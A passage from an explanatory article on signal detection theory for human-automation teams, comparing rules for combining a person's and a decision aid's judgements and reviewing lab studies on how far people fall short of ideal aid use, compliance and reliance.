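| 1 | 0.07 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 0.017 |
| 4.5 | −0.77 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.060 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −1.21 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.104 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The middle row describes the person from the example. Their unaided hit rate of 0.70 and false alarm rate of 0.10 are almost exactly right for someone who thinks a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If they still weighed the two errors this way and used the aid ideally, they would find 84 targets instead of 70 and raise 54 false alarms instead of about 90.

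In the last row, the team gets 89.6% of images right, slightly fewer than someone who clears every image without looking. The team still does better if a miss counts as ten false alarms, because its errors then add up to the equivalent of 197 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for clearing everything.

The team's d' stays between 2.52 and 2.54 in all three rows. The distance between the two cutoffs doesn't change either. The β after silence is always 36 times the β after an alarm, because the prevalence and the costs cancel when one is divided by the other. What remains is

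[HR/FAR] / [(1 − HR)/(1 − FAR)]

with both rates belonging to the aid. Meyer and Kuchar draw attention to this property, which is convenient for an evaluator. How far a person's β should move between alarm and silence depends on the aid alone, so an evaluator can check it without knowing how the person values misses. (On the evidence line, the gap is ln(36) divided by the person's d', so a less able person should move their cutoff further.)

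The number 36 also shows what the aid is worth to somebody who cannot see the image. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, used a quality control task of this kind, in which a red or green cue was the only information about each product. Such a user can only choose the answer with the higher expected value, so they should follow an alarm if

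PPV × value of a hit + (1 − PPV) × value of a false alarm

is greater than

PPV × value of a miss + (1 − PPV) × value of a correct rejection

where PPV is the positive predictive value. In the thousand-image example, this holds only if a miss costs more than 1.125 times as much as a false alarm. Above 40.5 times, the user should say "target" even when the aid is silent. With equal costs they should ignore the aid altogether and clear every image. Yet the same aid at the same cutoff raises the sighted person from 92.2% to 95.0%, because its verdicts help with images on which the person's own evidence is inconclusive.

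### Other ways to combine two opinions

The contingent criterion model is one of several rules a person might use. Bartlett and McCarley collected seven as benchmarks, and adding the mirror image of one makes eight.

Two of the rules need an aid that shows its score rather than just a verdict. Under *optimal weighting*, the person averages the aid's evidence with their own and gives each a weight proportional to its sensitivity. If the weights are a and b, the two peaks of the combined evidence are a·d'(person) + b·d'(aid) apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). Weights proportional to the two sensitivities make the ratio as large as possible:

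d' = √[d'(person)² + d'(aid)²]

*Uniform weighting* gives the person and the aid the same weight, so the person doesn't need to know which is better. Its d' is [d'(person) + d'(aid)]/√2. Ignoring the difference between them barely lowers d' in the example, where the sensitivities are 1.81 and 2.12, but would lower it much more if they were far apart. With sensitivities of 0.5 and 2, uniform weighting gives 1.77, which is worse than the better of the two alone.

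The remaining rules combine two yes-or-no answers:

- *Both must report a target.* The team's hit rate is the product of the two hit rates, and its false alarm rate is the product of the two false alarm rates.
- *Either may report a target.* The team misses a target only if both miss it, so its hit rate is 1 − (1 − HR of person)(1 − HR of aid). The false alarm rate has the same form.
- *The better party decides.* The team's d' is the higher of the two.
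- *Probability matching.* The person defers to the aid on a share of images equal to the aid's overall accuracy, here 89%, and follows their own judgement on the others.
- *Coin flip.* The person settles disagreements at random, which makes each team rate the average of the two individual rates.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 0.73 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
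| Uniform weighting | 0.73 | 0.015 | 2.78 |
| Contingent cutoffs | 0.66 | 0.018 | 2.52 |
| Both must report a target | 0.56 | 0.010 | 2.48 |
| Either may report a target | 0.94 | 0.190 | 2.43 |
| The better party decides | 0.80 | 0.100 | 2.12 |
| Probability matching | 0.79 | 0.100 | 2.08 |
| Coin flip | 0.75 | 0.100 | 1.96 |

The top three rows use the best cutoffs for equal costs, while the others use the person's ordinary answers, with rates of 0.70 and 0.10. (Anyone who copies the formulas from the archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper should correct three misprints. c needs a plus sign between the z terms, optimal weighting adds the squares of the two d' values, and the second term of the contingent false alarm rate begins with 1 − FAR of the aid.)

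The ranking depends largely on how much information each rule discards. Optimal weighting keeps both parties' evidence in full. Contingent cutoffs reduce the aid's evidence to a yes or no but keep the person's in full. The lower-ranked rules reduce both to a yes or no before combining them. In a series arrangement, the last party sees both the earlier verdict and its own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1992 proof that this arrangement is always at least as good as combining separate verdicts, provided every party acts optimally.

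Several of the simple rules are extreme settings of the two contingent cutoffs. Requiring both the person and the aid to report a target is the same as setting an infinitely high cutoff after silence. In the example, the ideal cutoff after silence is so high that the person rarely reports a target when the aid is silent, so this rule comes very close to the ideal. Letting either the person or the aid report a target is the same as setting an infinitely low cutoff after an alarm. Deferring to the aid on every image combines these two extremes, and ignoring the aid means using the same cutoff after silence and after an alarm.

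The "both" and "either" rules have nearly the same d' but suit very different purposes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the errors under "either" are as bad as 231 false alarms, and those under "both" are as bad as 449. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the totals are 177 for "either" and 53 for "both". Contingent cutoffs give the lowest totals, 197 in the first case and 50 in the second, because the person can adjust them to how bad each kind of error is.

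A person who uses the coin flip rule makes the system less sensitive than the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley included inefficient rules like this one because people working with aids often fall well short of the ideal.

### How much an aid can add

Evaluators often know only the two sensitivities. For them, Meyer and Kuchar offer a short formula for the best d' the team could reach with a yes-or-no aid:

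d' = √[d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 0.3 × d'(person) × d'(aid)]

The formula comes from computing the ideal team's d' for many pairs of sensitivities, using the best cutoff for the aid each time, and fitting a curve to the results. Its first two terms are those of optimal weighting, and the third accounts for the loss when the aid's score is reduced to a verdict. In the example, the formula gives 2.57, and the exact figure was 2.52. They differ partly because the aid's cutoff in the example is not the best one for the team.

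The formula accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values, but it fails for very weak aids. If the aid's d' is less than 0.3 times the person's, the formula gives the team a lower score than the person alone. This is impossible for an ideal user, who could ignore the aid.

Meyer and Kuchar's results suggest that an ideal team of person and aid does only modestly better than the better of the two alone. When both have a d' of 1, the team reaches about 1.3. If the person's d' stays at 1, the team reaches 1.08 with an aid whose d' is 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid whose d' is 2. In the last case the person adds almost nothing. The gain is largest when the two are about equally good.

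People can also lose the small gain that the aid offers. Meyer and Kuchar model this by making the gap between ln(β) after silence and ln(β) after an alarm too small or too large. They call the ratio of the actual gap to the ideal gap the person's "trust", although it measures how much the person depends on the aid, not how they feel about it. The following table applies this to the thousand images with equal costs by scaling both shifts away from the best unaided cutoff.

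| Gap, as a multiple of the ideal | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aid ignored) | 0.38 | 0.017 | 1.81 | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.011 | 2.36 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.018 | 2.52 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.057 | 2.37 | 92.7% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.091 | 2.18 | 89.8% |

Someone who shifts their criterion half as far as they should still gets about three-quarters of the possible improvement in percent correct. Someone who shifts it twice as far as they should loses most of that improvement, and at three times the ideal shift they would do better with no aid at all. Measured by d', halving and doubling the shift do about equal harm. Doubling it does more harm to percent correct because the person also accepts most of the aid's false alarms, which lower percent correct substantially when so few images have targets.

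This pattern holds when the aid and the person have similar ability. With a much weaker aid, Meyer and Kuchar find that too little dependence does little harm, while too much can make the team perform worse than the person would alone. With a much better aid, too little dependence is the danger, because the person keeps overruling verdicts that are more accurate than their own. They argue that an aid should either improve detection in this sense or bring some other benefit that its designers can specify, such as making the task less laborious or helping the person keep track of the situation.

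### Choosing the aid's cutoff for the team

We can now check Sorkin and Woods's claim about the aid's cutoff on the example. The aid's d' stays at 2.12, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and the person adapts ideally to whatever cutoff the designer chooses.

| Aid's cutoff | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false alarm rate | Aid alone | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.018 | 93.5% | 94.8% |
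| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.059 | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 89.0% | 95.0% |

The cutoff of 1.03 is best for the aid alone but the worst of the three for the team. At this strict cutoff the aid raises few false alarms, but the person could have rejected most of the ones it avoids. The aid also misses half the targets, and the person finds it hard to recover those because the aid is usually right when it doesn't flag an image. The best cutoff for the team is around 0.50, where the aid alone gets 17 more images per thousand wrong than at 1.03.

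The difference for the team is small, about three errors in a thousand images. Sorkin and Woods describe large gains, but those would come from adjusting the aid to the operator's workload. The ideal person in the table has unlimited attention and inspects every image with equal care.

*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested the same idea in a driving simulator. Drivers earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the probability that a gap was too small exceeded a threshold. The system missed no dangerous gaps but often gave false warnings when it used the threshold that would be best for a single detector. With the threshold calculated for a team, it gave no false warnings but missed some dangerous gaps. Drivers did best with the team threshold,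 and they did better with the single-detector threshold than with one at which the system never warned them.

Here the team threshold was stricter than the single-detector threshold, whereas in the table it is more lenient. Both cases are consistent with the person being able to correct some of the aid's errors. A driver can still notice a dangerous gap without a warning, so the aid can be set to allow more misses. In the same way, a screener can reject a false alarm, so the aid can be set to allow more false alarms.

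The experiment does not show that the drivers behaved as the model prescribes. When the system used the single-detector threshold, four of the ten sometimes ignored warnings and made risky passes, and Lehto and colleagues suggest that earlier false warnings may have led them to do so. An ideal driver would have discounted the warnings by the right amount from the start. The team threshold may therefore have produced better results partly because it gave real drivers fewer false warnings.

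### When both make the same mistakes

All the team scores above are based on the assumption that the person's errors and the aid's errors are independent within each row of the outcome table. Among target images, whether the aid alarms must be unrelated to how suspicious the image looks to the person, and the same must be true among target-free images. The person and the aid will still agree more often than chance over the whole set, because both are usually right.

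In the example, if the person and the aid err independently, they share 6 misses among the 100 targets (0.30 × 0.20) and 9 false alarms among the 900 target-free images. If their errors instead overlap completely, the person misses all 20 targets that the aid misses, plus 10 others, and both raise false alarms on the same 90 images. A team that reports a target when either party does then has the aid's hit rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.10. A team that reports a target only when both parties do has the person's rates, 0.70 and 0.10.

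For optimal weighting, there is a formula for the cases in between. If the two parties' evidence has a correlation of r within both kinds of image, the best achievable sensitivity is

d' = √{[d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 2r × d'(person) × d'(aid)] / (1 − r²)}

With no correlation, the formula gives the familiar 2.79. The result falls to 2.50 at a correlation of 0.25 and to 2.29 at 0.5. At 0.85, which is the person's d' divided by the aid's, it is 2.12, and the person's evidence adds nothing to the aid's. At still higher correlations the formula's result rises again, because the person's evidence could be used to subtract the noise they share with the aid, though it is hard to see how anyone would do that by eye. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, treat the general case, where an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, their individual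 sensitivities and the correlation between their observations. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) defines a "complementarity threshold" alongside the correlation between human and AI errors.

Overlap between the person's errors and the aid's does not affect the three least efficient rules, because none of them relies on the errors being independent. Under the coin flip, each of the team's rates is the average of the two individual rates however much the errors overlap. Probability matching and deferring to the better party also give the same rates as when the errors are independent.

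The person's and the aid's errors are likely to be correlated wherever targets vary in difficulty. A knife seen end-on among cables, for example, is hard to detect for almost any observer that works from the same X-ray. Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. The person finds 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, and the aid finds 98% and 62%, so their overall hit rates are the usual 0.70 and 0.80. Even if their errors are independent within each half, they both miss the same 10.5 targets in 100, instead of the 6 expected if their errors were independent across all targets.

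An aid that uses a different source of information from its user is more likely to err independently. In the cover story of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants sort a mineral by its colour while the aid tests its chemistry. The program actually drew the aid's evidence at random, so the aid's errors were unrelated to how the speckled images looked. The ideal scores are therefore a fair standard in such an experiment. For an aid that reads the same mammogram as the radiologist, Meyer and Kuchar's maximum is probably too high, as they acknowledge, and a radiologist who falls short of it may be using the aid quite well.

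An evaluator can check for overlap by having people judge the same images that the aid classified, without seeing its output, and counting how many targets both the people and the aid miss. The images must include many targets, because an overlap of 6 in 100 is easy to confuse by chance with one of 10 in 100.

The model also assumes that the person's sensitivity is the same after an alarm as after silence. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to have a different ROC curve for each, perhaps because an alarm made them look more carefully. A team could score above the calculated ideal if alarms do sharpen attention, but it will score below the ideal if people look less carefully after silence, even when both cutoffs are in the right place.

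## How far people in laboratory experiments fall short of the ideal

Researchers can measure how well people use an aid by having each participant do the same task with and without it. The unaided answers give the participant's own d'. The researchers already know the aid's d', because a program generates its verdicts. From these two values they calculate the d' the participant would reach under each rule for combining two opinions, and compare it with the d' the participant actually reaches with the aid.

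### Orange and blue dots

Bartlett and McCarley used this method in three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants. Each image was a square of random orange and blue dots. In a mostly orange image, every dot had a 52% chance of being orange, and in a mostly blue image it had a 48% chance. Participants had to decide which colour dominated, and the researchers scored orange as the target. The aid had a d' of 3 and favoured neither colour, so it was right on 93% of images. Participants knew this figure. The aid's verdict appeared for one second before the image. After some practice, participants judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without, and learned after every answer whether it was correct.

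In the first and third experiments, participants saw the aid's verdict with a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, they saw only the colour. In the third, they also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

The aid raised d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The following table shows each rule's predicted d' minus the d' that people reached, so a positive number means people did worse than the rule.

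| Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Either may report a target | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The better party decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
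| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

People came closest to probability matching, under which they would have deferred to the aid on 93% of images and followed their own judgement on the rest. The pooled difference of 0.11 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.22. The shortfall from ideal contingent cutoffs could not, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.80. (With baggage images instead of dots, people did worse still and came closest to the coin flip, according to *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*.)

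The pooled figures imply an average d' of about 2.2 without the aid, 2.7 with it and 3.4 for an ideal user. People therefore got a little under half of the improvement the aid could have given them. Per thousand images, they made about 160 errors without the aid and 100 with it. They would have made about 70 if they had copied the aid every time, and about 50 if they had used it ideally.

By the standard of the ideal, this is disuse of the aid. The participants clearly benefited from it, but they would have done better by simply following it without looking at the images. They could in principle have noticed this, because they knew the aid's accuracy and received feedback on their own accuracy.

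### Why a matching score does not reveal the strategy

The cutoffs show that the match with probability matching is a coincidence. Someone who followed that rule would defer to this aid on 93 of every hundred images and agree with it on most of the other seven, so they would overrule it on little more than one. The participants' cutoffs imply that they overruled it on nearly one image in ten. They corrected more of the aid's errors than a probability matcher would, but they also introduced more errors, and the resulting d' was about the same. Many different pairs of cutoffs give the same d'. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can use the rule to forecast roughly how well people will do with an aid, even if people don't follow it.

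The contingent criterion model, fitted to participants' answers, gave an average c of −0.54 after the aid reported orange and 0.60 after it reported blue. The ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19, so participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

A different model, in which the person copies the aid on some share of images and ignores it on the others, fitted almost equally well. A person with sluggish cutoffs overrules the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas a person who sometimes copies the aid overrules it just as often when their evidence is weak. The experiments could not distinguish these patterns because all the images were about equally difficult.

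Bartlett and McCarley favour the sluggish-cutoff explanation for two reasons. First, people are known to move their cutoffs too little when prevalence or payoffs change, and an aid's verdict in effect changes the probability of a target. Second, the deference model fitted best when the share of copied images varied between people from none to all, with no typical value, which they find implausible. They instead describe all the participants as too cautious in moving their cutoffs.

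That last claim is doubtful because the intervals behind it are for the average cutoff, not individual cutoffs. After a report of orange, the interval ran from −0.70 to −0.39. With more than 100 people, an interval that wide implies that individual cutoffs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, so some participants probably moved their cutoffs far enough or too far.

Moving the cutoff too little also seems too small an error to explain the whole shortfall. A person with an unaided d' of 2.2 who always moved the cutoff half as far as they should would reach about 3.0 with this aid, but the participants averaged 2.7. The large differences between people might account for the rest, since those who hardly moved their cutoffs would score much lower. People may also have made a second kind of error.

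Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found evidence for a second kind of inefficient strategy. Participants in their two experiments classified cases from numerical readings, and the task was harder for some groups because their readings overlapped more. The best-fitting model was a mixture of the two models, in which the person chooses at random on each trial between using a cutoff that shifts too little in response to the aid and copying the aid's answer.

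If that is right, a shortfall in d' does not always come from disuse alone. Someone who mixes the strategies gives the aid too little weight on many images and too much on those where they copy its answer without considering their own evidence.

### More reliable aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right on 60%, 85% or 96% of trials. The two better aids improved d', but the 60% aid did not. Yet people were close to the ideal with the 60% aid and far from it with the better ones. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explains that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so people who give every aid too little weight will look efficient when the aid is bad.

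The usual measure of *efficiency* in psychophysics is the squared ratio of observed d' to ideal d'. For the pooled dot experiments it is about 63%. But someone who ignores a weak aid still scores high on this measure, as the following figures show for an unaided d' of 2.2.

| Aid is right on | Ideal aided d' | Possible gain in d' | Efficiency if the person ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of images | 2.24 | 0.04 | 97% |
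| 85% of images | 2.79 | 0.59 | 62% |
| 96% of images | 3.74 | 1.54 | 35% |

An efficiency of 97% is therefore little evidence of how someone uses an aid unless the aid could have improved their performance. The share of the possible gain is easier to interpret, since ignoring the aid scores zero. It is unreliable for the 60% aid, however, because nobody can reliably measure a share of 0.04. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting the unaided, aided and ideal d' together.

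*Leaving money on the table* (2025), by Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley, varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 people. Participants fell short of the ideal throughout, and by the most with the most reliable aid and in the hardest task. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it gets better or the task gets harder.

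In theory, difficulty should matter because the ideal shift in the cutoff grows as the person's own d' falls. With the aid from the dot experiments, a person with a d' of 2.2 should move the cutoff by 1.2 in each direction. If a harder task halves their d' to 1.1, they should move it by 2.4. Someone who moves it only 50% further on the harder task, instead of twice as far, depends on the aid more than before but is further from the ideal.

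This may reconcile the result with *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which found that in difficult tasks people were more likely to seek an aid's help and the aid influenced them more. That experiment also measured efficiency differently, by comparing people's aided performance with their own unaided performance. By that measure, efficiency can rise with difficulty while people fall further behind an ideal user.

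People do not always depend on the aid more when the task is hard. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an aid called Caskade. The advice was right on all of the easy problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 58% of the hard ones. Students followed it on 81% of the easy problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 64% of the hard ones. Because the advice was less accurate on harder problems, following it less often there was partly justified, and the drop in agreement alone does not show disuse.

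### Self-confidence and the wish to contribute

People might underuse a good aid because they overrate themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Their 80 students inspected pictures of bars and rejected those that seemed to come from faulty products. Half the products were faulty. Working alone, the students had an average d' of 1.79. Half the students then worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half with one that was right 70% of the time. Within each group, half learned after every decision whether they had been correct.

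In the table, a shift is how far people lowered their cutoff after an alarm or raised it after silence. The ideal values are for a person with a d' of 1.79 if the aid's errors were unrelated to the bars.

| Aid | Feedback | Shift after alarm | Shift after silence | Ideal shift | Aided d' | Ideal d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.48 | 2.83 |
| Right 90% of the time | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
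| Right 70% of the time | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| Right 70% of the time | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 1.98 |

Students' confidence in their own decisions did not seem to explain why they underused the better aid. Their confidence before using an aid had no significant correlation with how far they shifted their cutoffs or how well they did with the aid. Trust in the aid did correlate with the shift after silence (0.31) and with aided d' (0.32). But these correlations pool both aids, and the better aid produced more trust and more dependence, so they might reflect the aid's quality rather than differences between people. Wiczorek and Meyer measured confidence and trust with only one question each.

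With the weaker aid, the students did worse than they had alone. A small shift in the cutoff could have raised their d' from 1.79 to about 1.98, and with feedback their average shifts were close to the right size. Wiczorek and Meyer say the students should have ignored the aid because it could not improve their sensitivity, which would be true if they could only choose between their own judgement and the aid's.

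The size of the shifts therefore cannot explain the loss, but occasional copying can. Someone who copied the weaker aid on a random fifth of the products and otherwise judged as well as before would have a d' of about 1.6. Such copying fits the mixture that Tikhomirov and colleagues found. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since everyone worked unaided first and the aided block was more than three times as long.

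Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the work as a joint task and want both sides to contribute. If so, people would accept some advice from a poor aid because they feel they ought to use it, and overrule a good aid to contribute themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer compare this with research on human advisers, in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received.

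A wish to contribute would explain both overuse and underuse, but Wiczorek and Meyer proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not measure the wish. They suggest testing it by changing who is responsible for the decision. If the explanation is right, people should use a good aid more when the task belongs mainly to the aid.

Combining two opinions is hard, and it seems to be harder when one of them comes from a machine. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that teams of a person and an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. Two people can tell each other how sure they are, which may account for part of the difference.

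### What has helped

An aid can also display a confidence value beside its verdict. In the dot experiments, "Orange 2.14" meant odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of orange, whereas "Orange 0.20" meant odds of less than 2 to 1. Participants knew that a higher number meant a more trustworthy verdict, but not how to convert it into odds. They could still have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own eyes when it was low.

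The numbers made no measurable difference. The aid raised d' by 0.07 more in the second experiment, which had no numbers, than in the first. But the uncertainty is large, and the data are compatible with the numbers having raised d' by up to 0.27. Ideal use of them would have raised it by about 0.31, so ideal use is unlikely, but a smaller, useful benefit is still possible.

Difficulty converting the aid's number into a strength of evidence doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried raw values, likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, verbal descriptions, and words combined with a position on the screen. People used the aid inefficiently in every format, even though a likelihood ratio already measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer, so the user needn't know how the aid's raw values vary. Bartlett and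 McCarley had earlier suggested that people may ignore the extra information to save the effort of reading and remembering it.

Other experiments with graded aids have had mixed results. In a task where people searched for an unusually distorted shape among similar ones, Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, compared a yes-or-no aid with three graded aids that could also give an "uncertain" response. All four had a d' of 2. When the graded aids gave a definite answer, it was correct 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the yes-or-no aid, but they gave definite answers less often. Every aid improved detection, but the graded aids showed only a trend towards improving it more. Swanson also reviews earlier studies, some of which found that graded warnings helped drivers and pilots and some of which found no benefit.

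In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback raised d' from 2.00 to 2.48 with the better aid but made no difference with the weaker one. Feedback alone is evidently not enough to bring people to the ideal, because participants in the dot experiments received it after every answer and still fell well short. Adding points for correct answers did not clearly help them.

Explaining the aid's reasoning may be more promising. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that Caskade considered the rules of navigation, which normally favour turning right, as well as safety and efficiency. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment. They also followed fewer of its wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%, so they were not simply more willing to agree. But the earlier version of Caskade did not consider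 the rules, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the explanation and how much from the change in the aid.

In the second experiment, 56 students were randomly assigned to see recommendations with or without confidence ratings. Those who saw ratings followed 75% of the recommendations and the others followed 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ratings were not very helpful. They ranged from 65% to 69% on hard problems and from 75% to 80% on easy ones, while the aid's accuracy rose from 58% to 100%. A user who took the ratings literally would have trusted the aid too much on the hard problems and too little on the easy ones.

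*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found that explanations helped and confidence information did not, in a task where people chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a job. Choosing a vehicle or steering a ship requires weighing several factors, and an explanation can show which ones the aid used. How an explanation could help is less clear when the user only has to decide whether an image contains more orange than blue.

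## What happens when an aid errs by false alarms rather than misses

The aid in the dot experiments favoured neither colour. Aids in practical use are often biased toward one kind of error because their designers fear the other kind more. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) report in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that software for finding naval mines in sonar images typically has a liberal cutoff, because a missed mine does far more harm than a false alarm.

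The aid in the thousand-image example has a d' of 2.12. A designer can move its cutoff without changing d', but the user then gets a very different tool.

| Aid's cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1.03) | 51 | 49 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| As before (0.22) | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0.47 | 0.976 |
| Lax (−0.58) | 95 | 5 | 285 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

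Three-quarters of the strict aid's alarms are correct, compared with one-quarter of the lax aid's. But an image that the lax aid doesn't flag almost certainly has no target, whereas 49 of the 933 images that the strict aid doesn't flag have one. A single measure of how much someone depends on an aid would not show this difference.

### Splitting the answers by the aid's verdict

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, *compliance* (acting on an alarm) and *reliance* (not acting when there is no alarm). To measure them, an evaluator separates the person's answers by whether the aid raised an alarm. Suppose the person in the example answers as follows when working with the original aid:

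| | Target images | Called "target" | Target-free images | Called "target" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alarms | 80 | 68 | 90 | 20 |
| Aid is silent | 20 | 8 | 810 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 900 | 36 |

Compliance is the share of all alarms, true or false, after which the person says "target". Here it is 88 out of 170, or 0.52. Reliance is the share of silences after which the person says "no target", here 806 out of 830, or 0.97. The team's hit rate is 0.76 and its false alarm rate is 0.04, so its d' is 2.46.

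Each row of the table also has its own d' and c. After an alarm, the person's hit and false-alarm rates are 0.85 and 0.22, which give a d' of 1.80 and a c of −0.14. After silence, they are 0.40 and 0.02, which give a d' of 1.81 and a c of 1.16. The aid does not make the person better at judging the images, since their unaided d' was also 1.81. The team gains because the person moves the cutoff by 1.29 between silence and alarm, about two-thirds of the ideal 1.98.

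With an unaided baseline, the evaluator can see where the rest went missing. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, define the two behaviours as shifts away from that baseline:

shift after alarm = c unaided − c after alarm

shift after silence = c after silence − c unaided

The person's unaided c was 0.38, so the shifts are 0.51 after an alarm and 0.78 after silence. An alarm multiplies the odds of a target by HR/FAR, which is 8 for this aid, and silence divides them by (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR), which is 4.5. Taking logarithms and dividing by the person's d' gives ideal shifts of 1.15 for an alarm and 0.83 for silence. This person therefore responds to silence almost as strongly as they should, but to alarms less than half as strongly as they should. Training them to depend more on the aid in general would not address this difference.

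For the strict aid, the ideal shifts are 1.85 after an alarm and 0.39 after silence. For the lax aid, they are 0.61 and 1.45. A person who switches from the strict aid to the lax one should therefore give alarms less weight and silence more.

### Why agreement alone proves little

Many experiments report only how often people agree with the aid. These are the agreement rates of several different users of the original aid.

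| | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Person who ignores the aid | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Person in the example | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Ideal user, miss as bad as a false alarm | 0.46 | 0.995 |
| Ideal user, miss 4.5 times as bad | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Ideal user, miss ten times as bad | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Person who copies the aid | 1 | 1 |

Someone who never looks at the aid still agrees with it on 89% of the images it doesn't flag, because both are usually right about harmless images. A compliance of 0.52 is too high if misses and false alarms are equally bad, and too low if a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Raw agreement doesn't show whether compliance is too high or too low, or whether the person followed the right alarms.

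For a given person and given consequences of error, the ideal cutoff after an alarm depends only on the aid's positive predictive value, and the ideal cutoff after silence depends only on its negative predictive value. If an aid starts to miss more targets but its alarms are right as often as before, an ideal user will trust its silences less and treat its alarms as before. Researchers can test whether people do the same by changing one predictive value and holding the other constant.

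People respond, at least roughly, to the predictive value relevant to each behaviour. Schuler's (2024) meta-analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, examined how often people followed the aid without checking it. Blind compliance rose with the positive predictive value (a slope of 0.74), and blind reliance rose with the negative predictive value (a slope of 0.89). Researchers disagree about whether each behaviour also responds to the other value, which it should ignore.

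### Whether false alarms do more damage

In two experiments reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had 32 and 24 people fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and watch for system failures, with an aid that warned them of failures. When the aid was unreliable, its false alarms were associated with worse detection of failures, and its misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that how people respond to alarms and how they respond to silence are relatively independent. The results are roughly what we would expect if so, because people who distrust alarms handle them badly, while people who distrust silence keep checking the gauges and neglect their other tasks.

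There were hints that false alarms did harm on both sides. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes in a similar simulation and found that when false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. But people in these flights typically encountered only two or three errors of the more frequent kind, and the measures of the other tasks were weak.

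Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore designed an experiment with far more errors. (A journal version appeared in 2007.) Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge. They had to calculate the gauge's safe range from a safe value and a permitted deviation, such as 5,500 and 800, and press a key if the needle left that range. The gauge failed on 40 of the 80 trials that counted.

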